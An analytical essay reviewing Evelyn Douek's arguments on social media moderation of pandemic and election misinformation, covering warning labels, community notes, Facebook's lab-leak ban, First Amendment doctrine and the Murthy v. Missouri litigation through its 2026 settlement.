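Douek's December essay describes a year that transformed the internet, whereas the Columbia article, published the following April, found that the change was more in rhetoric than in substance. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the essay focuses more on what companies decided and the article on how they decide. Douek had good evidence of continuity in how they decide, including Facebook's existing rule against physically harmful falsehoods.

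The change in 2020 was more than rhetorical, even if the companies had been weighing speech against harm for years. Facebook deleted claims in December that it would have left up in January. The companies also intervened on subjects where they had specifically refused to act. In an interview with WIRED, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Better Than Nothing* (2020), Douek predicted that people would remember 2020 as the year platforms "finally accepted that they have some responsibility" for content.

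### Why not treat every falsehood this way?

Critics asked why platforms that could remove false claims about a virus did not remove every other kind of false claim. In 2021, Douek first questioned whether platforms had shown they could remove false claims about the virus, since nobody outside the companies knew how well they had enforced their pandemic rules. She added that making the emergency measures permanent and extending them to all subjects would greatly increase the platforms' unaccountable power over public debate.

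Her other reasons concern how health claims differ from political ones. No body has the standing in politics that the World Health Organization had on COVID-19, so moderators of political claims will make more errors, and more people will dispute what counts as an error. The harms also differ, and the mildest remedy that works may differ too. A false cure may justify deletion, while a misleading account of an opponent's tax plan does not justify even a label. Douek did not claim that health and politics separate cleanly, and she did not decide whether the health rules were a good model for other false speech.

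The election labels suggest that platforms might workably label political claims that are specific enough to check against an accepted authority. Who may vote by mail and when the polls close are political questions in one sense, but election officials can answer them. For claims of victory, Twitter named broadcasters and news agencies whose calls it would treat as official. Having a checkable claim and an accepted authority mattered more than whether the subject was health. Douek's reasoning supports extending labels to such claims, but not a general policy of correcting politicians.

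She was warier by the next summer. Douek (2021), in *More Content Moderation Is Not Always Better*, described a ratchet in which each new tool creates an expectation that companies will use it, so that "can moderate implies ought to moderate". Labels are especially prone to this because they seem to have few drawbacks.

### What the companies disclosed about the election

In October 2020, Douek said nobody knew whether labels worked. She said platforms were changing labels from blue to red without evidence that colour mattered, and that labels added hours later, after a post had gone viral, were of little use. After the election, she called the early results "promising" in a comment to the New York Times, reproduced in Berkman Klein Center's *Twitter says it labeled 0.2% of all election-related tweets as disputed* (2020). But in her December essay, she again said the effect on the spread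 of falsehoods was unknown.

Twitter had released the most detail. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reports that Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets between 27 October and 11 November, or 0.2% of those about the election, and put almost 500 of them behind warning screens. Of the people who saw these tweets, 74% saw them after Twitter had added the label, so about a quarter saw them without one. Quote tweets of labelled tweets fell by 29%, which Twitter attributed to its prompt.

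Twitter had also nudged users to quote any tweet rather than retweet it. Twitter (2020) found that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, for a net fall of 20% in sharing. That is a large effect for one extra click, but the prompt slowed true and false tweets alike. The added comments were seldom thoughtful, and 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter dropped the prompt in December. It had already restored recommendations of tweets from accounts users did not follow, because pausing them had made no statistically significant difference to the amount of misinformation.

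Facebook said it had labelled more than 180 million posts between March and election day. Fortune (2020) pointed out that the company gave no figure for the falsehoods it had missed. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Knows That Adding Labels To Trump's False Claims Does Little*, Facebook's internal data showed that labels reduced reshares of Trump's posts by only about 8%, and those posts remained among the most engaging on the platform.

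That seems to conflict with Facebook's report in April that 95% of people who saw a pandemic warning did not go on to view the post. But the pandemic warnings covered the post, while the election labels left it visible, and Facebook gave no comparison figure for posts without a warning.

### Field studies and experiments

*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021), the best-known field study, found that Trump's labelled tweets spread further than his unlabelled ones, which seems at first to show that labels backfired. Blocking engagement with a tweet limited its spread on Twitter, but the blocked messages remained popular on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The sample was 1,149 political tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021, of which 303 carried labels, according to *Despite warning labels, Trump's election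 misinformation tweets spread widely across social media* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021).

The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect. Twitter may have labelled the tweets that were going to spread anyway. An earlier analysis by the same centre, *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, found that labelled tweets spread less on average than unlabelled ones, but that Trump's were an exception. Twitter could have measured the labels' effect by hiding each label from a random group of users and comparing how often the two groups shared the tweet.

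Survey experiments do assign labels at random, and their results are more encouraging. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. But participants were rating headlines in a survey that labeled a high proportion of the false ones, while most false posts on a real platform have no label.

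Those unlabelled posts may even benefit, because readers who see warnings on some posts may assume the rest have been checked. Douek mentioned this "implied truth effect" in October 2020, and Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested it in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, participants who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When half of the false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the others. The warnings still reduced the overall figure to about 26%. If both effects stayed the same size, labelling less than about a third of false headlines would increase the overall figure. But the effect on unlabelled headlines would probably shrink, since readers who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence.

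For a long time, the public had little evidence about downranking beyond the companies' own claims. Facebook said that fact-checked stories lost 80% of their impressions, and YouTube said that changes to its algorithm had cut viewing of "borderline" videos from recommendations by 70%. As Douek noted, both figures are relative, so they don't show how much of this content people still saw. Researchers have since found a way to test ranking without a platform's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing less partisan hostility warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore change attitudes, though the experiment did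 not test the downranking of false posts.

Community notes replace the company's judgement with that of users. Twitter, now X, began testing the system in 2021. Volunteers write corrections, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a public note with an estimate of how the same posts would have spread without one. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared but by only about 12% over the whole life of the post, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note arrived. Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found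 no significant fall in engagement with misleading tweets after the system's introduction, and suspected that notes came too late. The studies are compatible, because notes can work well on the posts that get them in time and still make little difference to the platform as a whole.

### Vaccine posts on Facebook

Facebook's vaccine rules were the strictest test of the approach that Douek described in December 2020. In February 2021 the company expanded its list of banned claims to include that vaccines are toxic or cause autism, and it continued to label and downrank other claims that fact-checkers rated false. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with public anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine pages and groups before and after the policy changes. Facebook had removed some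 anti-vaccine content, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. The researchers blamed the platform's design, which gives determined users many ways to reach the same audience.

Even perfect enforcement would have missed most of the persuasive material. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated in early 2021. They used experiments with 18,725 people to estimate how much seeing each link would reduce the intention to get vaccinated, then multiplied by the number of people who had seen it. Links that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but accounted for only 0.3% of views. Unflagged sceptical links reduced the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 46 times as much overall.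 The most viewed of these, with nearly 55 million views, was a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. The doctor had died, so fact-checkers could hardly have rated the headline false.

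## The backlash and Douek's later judgement, 2021 to 2026

A rule against false claims could not have covered the Chicago Tribune headline, but in early 2021 Facebook was still adding to the list of claims it would remove. On 8 February, Rosen announced the addition that became critics' favourite example of a platform going too far: Facebook would delete posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", and might delete pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing the claim. Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus.

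In the Yale Law Journal Forum essay of 13 January 2025, Douek argued that platforms had overstepped their role during the pandemic and that people trusted them less as a result. One of her main examples was the ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made.

### How the line between health and politics gave way

In 2020 the platforms had treated health claims differently from political ones, on the grounds that health claims were directly linked to physical harm and that there were accepted authorities on health. Douek gave four reasons why this distinction broke down.

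Official guidance kept changing. Within months, masks went from unnecessary to compulsory in many places, and platforms that had banned mask advertisements had to lift those bans. Neither the platforms nor the health authorities explained the reversals well, so critics cited them as proof that anyone who suppresses false claims will also suppress true ones.

Politicians also turned medical claims into signs of party loyalty. President Trump promoted miracle cures and politicized mask-wearing, so agreeing with him about a drug became a way to support him. Platforms drew criticism whether they removed such claims or left them up.

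Meanwhile the companies were talking to the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They never clearly explained where they drew the line between relying on the CDC for facts and letting the government decide which posts to remove. Because they disclosed so little, outsiders could easily suspect that the government was making those decisions.

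The category of "medical misinformation" kept growing as politicians wanted more removals and platforms extended their rules to claims with a much weaker link to physical harm. Douek compared someone who swallows a fake cure with someone who burns down a phone mast because they believe 5G signals spread the virus. The first does not know the danger, while the second knows that they are destroying property.

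The claim that the virus was man-made had an even weaker link to harm. In March 2020 Clegg had listed theories about the virus's origin among claims that "don't directly result in physical harm", which was why Facebook labelled and downranked them instead of deleting them. The claim was no more dangerous to readers' health in February 2021. No authority could rule it out either, as Facebook acknowledged when it lifted the ban. So neither of the original reasons for special treatment applied, and Facebook was already using a milder remedy.

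In July 2021 Nick Clegg asked colleagues why Facebook had removed the claim. One replied, in an email that later became evidence in court, that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". The employee added that Facebook should not have banned four claims, which fact-checkers had rated false, without assessing whether they did harm. The email strongly supports Douek's account of a category that grew under pressure. It is weaker evidence of government control, since it mentions no threat and Joe Biden had been president for only 19 days when the ban began.

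Many people, including Douek, describe this as a ban on the lab-leak theory. Facebook's wording was narrower, because a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory.

### What American law does about false speech

Douek looked to First Amendment law for lessons, although it does not bind private companies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that upholding the law would let the government draw up a list of subjects on which it could punish false statements. He accepted that the government may punish perjury, fraud and defamation, where the lie does a definite harm. Kennedy wrote for only four of the nine justices. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other votes for the result, and Breyer's opinion used a kind of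 proportionality review. The case as a whole is therefore closer to Douek's earlier writing than Kennedy's opinion is.

Douek concluded that rules against false claims, even about medicine, must define the falsehood narrowly and connect it to a specific harm. She gave a recent example from Florida, where the state health department told television stations not to run advertisements supporting abortion rights. The department called the advertisements a "sanitary nuisance" and said their claims were false and endangered pregnant women. A federal judge found that the department had violated the First Amendment.

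Doctors seem to be an exception. A doctor who gives a patient bad advice may lose a malpractice suit or face professional discipline, but can give the same advice to millions of television viewers without penalty. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt calls this the "Dr. Oz paradox", after the television doctor Mehmet Oz. This seems backwards, since the broadcast could hurt many more people.

Douek attributed the difference to the relationship between doctor and patient. The patient is vulnerable and knows much less than the doctor, who has a duty to put the patient's interests first. The doctor also represents the medical profession, whose standards courts use to judge the advice. A television audience has no such relationship with the speaker. American courts have also been reluctant to let governments decide which ideas are too dangerous for public debate, partly because governments have often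 decided badly.

Even this exception is narrow. In 2022 California passed a law against doctors giving patients COVID-19 "misinformation", which it defined in terms of scientific consensus. One federal court upheld the law. Four weeks later another found it unconstitutionally vague, observing that consensus was especially hard to identify for a disease scientists had studied for only a few years. California repealed the law in 2023.

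Platforms have neither a doctor's duty to a patient nor a profession's body of knowledge. During the pandemic they relied on public health agencies for authority. When agencies disagreed or fell behind the evidence, platforms had no accepted way of reaching a different answer, whereas a medical body could weigh the research using its own methods.

The comparison helps explain why people resented the platforms as judges of medicine, but it does not show that platforms should leave medical claims alone. A newspaper editor has no medical authority either, and can still refuse to print a letter recommending bleach. The Supreme Court recognised a similar right for platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and Douek accepts it. She worries that users will not regard the companies' decisions as legitimate, which depends on how people react to removals rather than on legal doctrine.

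### What Douek would still remove

Douek still wanted platforms to moderate content. She would let them remove posts directly linked to serious physical harm, such as advice to treat a deadly disease with a harmful or ineffective cure, but would have them leave up claims about 5G and the origin of the virus. She would apply stricter rules to advertisements, because a platform that carries them is helping someone make a sale.

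She would also make an exception for political arguments about a treatment that readers cannot get. This exception comes from a Facebook Oversight Board case. In October 2020 a user posted in a French-language Facebook group with more than 500,000 members, accusing France's medicines regulator of a scandal for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin for COVID-19. The user called the treatment harmless and asked what society had to lose by letting doctors prescribe it. About 50,000 people saw the post before Facebook removed it, saying that claims of a cure could lead people to ignore precautions or medicate themselves.

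In *Claimed COVID cure*, published in January 2021, the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post about a supposed cure. The user was trying to change government policy and had not urged anyone to take the drugs without a prescription, which France required. The board thought Facebook had assumed that every false claim about a cure was imminently dangerous. It wanted the company to consider who was speaking, their exact words, the post's reach and whether readers could obtain the treatment. It also told Facebook to use milder measures than removal when a post did not threaten imminent physical harm. Eleven days later, Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made.

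This standard is sensible but demanding. The board acknowledged that the group might have members outside France, and noted that Facebook had provided no evidence of a danger to them. Requiring the company to justify a removal is fair to the person who posted, but it doesn't protect a reader who lives where the drug is easy to buy. A moderator would also need to know several countries' prescription rules and to tell a policy argument from medical advice. Software often cannot do either, so a platform could adopt Douek's narrower rule and still remove many posts that the rule protects.

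Douek also proposed that companies separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who deal with government officials, so that an official's complaint about a post would be less likely to influence the decision whether to remove it. This would help with individual posts, but it would probably not have prevented the ban on the man-made claim, because there the pressure changed the rule itself. The separation would also have to protect the people who write the rules.

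### Did Douek change her position?

In her Lawfare article of March 2020, Douek called the category of content that platforms were removing "relatively narrow", though she also described Twitter's list of forbidden claims as long. In 2025 she wrote that the category had started out limited and then expanded. That is a fair description of Facebook's rules but too generous to Twitter's, which covered harmless remedies from the start. Platforms were also removing posts about 5G by April 2020. Some of the overreach she later criticised therefore dates from the weeks when she approved of the new rules, and her 2025 essay does not reconsider that approval.

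Douek's test for removing a post has changed less than her judgement of the platforms. In both 2020 and 2025 she gave most weight to direct physical harm. She would still let platforms remove posts recommending ineffective cures for a deadly disease, which would cover some of the harmless remedies on Twitter's list. She had been warning about the companies' unchecked power since April 2020. But in March 2020 she did not consider that deleting false claims might make people less willing to believe true ones, a possibility that was central to her argument by 2025. She also conceded that criticism is easier with hindsight, and that the platforms may have had no good option at the time.

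### The case that platforms did too little

Many Democrats thought the platforms had removed too little. In July 2021 President Biden accused them of "killing people" by letting vaccine misinformation spread, a charge he soon softened. Douek agreed that online health misinformation causes deaths. She cited a 2022 estimate by the health law scholar Michelle Mello that misinformation may have kept as many as 12 million people in the United States from getting a COVID-19 vaccine, which would have meant about 300 additional deaths a day. If stricter moderation could have prevented most of those deaths, it would have been worth a great many wrongly deleted posts.

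However, the estimate is of misinformation's effect, not of how many lives moderation could have saved. Facebook's stricter vaccine rules had not reduced overall engagement with anti-vaccine content, and unflagged links caused most of the harm, so more removals would probably have prevented only a small share of the deaths. But even 1% of 300 deaths a day is more than a thousand deaths a year, so this argument for removing dangerous claims remains serious.

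It is a poor argument for letting the government define them. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed removing platforms' legal immunity for health misinformation, with the Secretary of Health and Human Services helping to decide what counted. She had complained that platforms were failing to ban the "Disinformation Dozen", a group of prominent vaccine critics. One of them, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became health secretary in February 2025. Had Klobuchar's bill become law, he would have helped decide what counted as health misinformation.

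### The censorship claim and *Murthy v. Missouri*

Many Republicans believed the government had used the platforms to censor its critics. Officials may try to persuade a company to remove a post, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies. In July 2023, a district judge in Louisiana ordered many of the defendants to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but upheld part of it.

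In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The plaintiffs wanted to prevent future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something one of the officials did. The majority thought the evidence fell well short, since the platforms had started restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications at issue began and had their own reasons to moderate. The officials' frequent contacts with the platforms in 2021 had also largely ended by 2022. The majority still accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions.

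The court did not decide whether that role was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have decided it in the plaintiffs' favour. The National Constitution Center quotes his view that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech, "and that is what happened in this case".

Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. According to DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024), he said that senior White House officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He added that Facebook had made the final decisions itself and would not make some of them again. Together, the letter and the email to Clegg are good evidence that political pressure influenced Facebook's rules. To show coercion, a plaintiff would also have to connect a particular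 removal to a threat of punishment.

The case went back to Louisiana, where the judge let the plaintiffs seek more evidence. President Trump later returned to office and, on his first day, issued an order declaring that the previous administration had censored Americans. The government now endorsed the central accusation of a lawsuit it was defending. Jay Bhattacharya, a health researcher and one of the original plaintiffs, left the case to become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he had sued.

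The parties settled on 23 March 2026. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and a federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish five named platforms for carrying the plaintiffs' posts. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' posts. Officials may still give platforms information and tell them that a post is wrong. The parties agreed that the settlement is not an admission that the allegations were true.

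Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general before becoming a senator, presented it differently. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt (2026) stated in a subheading of its press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, that the settlement "concludes" that the government had censored protected speech. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, replied that no court had made such a finding and that the agencies remained free to do what they had actually done. Renée DiResta is not a neutral observer, since critics had accused her former research group at Stanford of taking part in the censorship, but the terms of the decree support her point that there was no such finding.

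Related cases also ended in 2026. The Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit by the writer Alex Berenson, whom Twitter had banned in 2021. In July, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported the dismissal of a lawsuit against disinformation researchers. The settlements did not resolve the question of coercion, which the Supreme Court had also left undecided.

### The companies retreat

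Twitter abandoned its pandemic rules first, in November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought the company. It announced the decision in one sentence added to its 2020 post *Updating our approach to misleading information*. Users noticed the sentence several days later, according to CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy*, and public health experts worried that the change would discourage vaccination.

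Meta followed on 7 January 2025, announcing that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt community notes. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told Jordan's committee that YouTube would offer a chance to return to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules it no longer applied.

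Douek had criticised the earlier retreats because the companies renounced their old policies without explaining what principle would replace them. She saw this as no less political than the original expansion, with the pressure now coming from the other side. Meta's timing, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, fits that description. A company can still adopt a better rule for political reasons, and dropping a rule against claims about the virus's origin was an improvement whatever the motive.

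### Did removals make people less trusting?

Douek argued that people trust an expert consensus partly because they can see it survive open challenge. If a platform hides the challenge, people may suspect the experts could not have answered it. She quoted DiResta's 2020 warning that takedowns turn propaganda into "forbidden knowledge" and can increase demand for it. People who think a platform is slanting the debate may also distrust the medical advice it promotes.

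This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Douek cited a Pew Research Center report showing that Americans' trust in scientists fell sharply during the pandemic, and a study that found people who trusted science were more willing to be vaccinated. Neither isolates the effect of moderation. Trust fell while governments were closing schools, requiring masks and changing their advice, and any of these could have contributed. A proper test would compare similar groups of users who encountered different numbers of removals. The platforms were best placed to run one, but Meta declined even to review its pandemic measures.

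Research on milder interventions gives some reason to doubt that a backlash cancels out the benefits of moderation. Many researchers once feared that correcting a false belief would strengthen it, but Douek herself noted that later studies found this was rare. The warning labels that Martel and Rand studied worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. These results do not refute Douek's argument, because deleting a post may provoke more resentment than labelling it.

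Douek's claim that removals damaged trust in the platforms themselves is better supported, since critics cited Facebook's ban on the claim that the virus was man-made for years afterwards. But the ban does not explain all of the hostility. Critics blamed platforms in general for it, even though Twitter and YouTube had allowed the claim, so a more cautious company would still have taken some of the blame. They also called labels and downranking censorship, and conservatives had been accusing the platforms of censorship since at least 2018.
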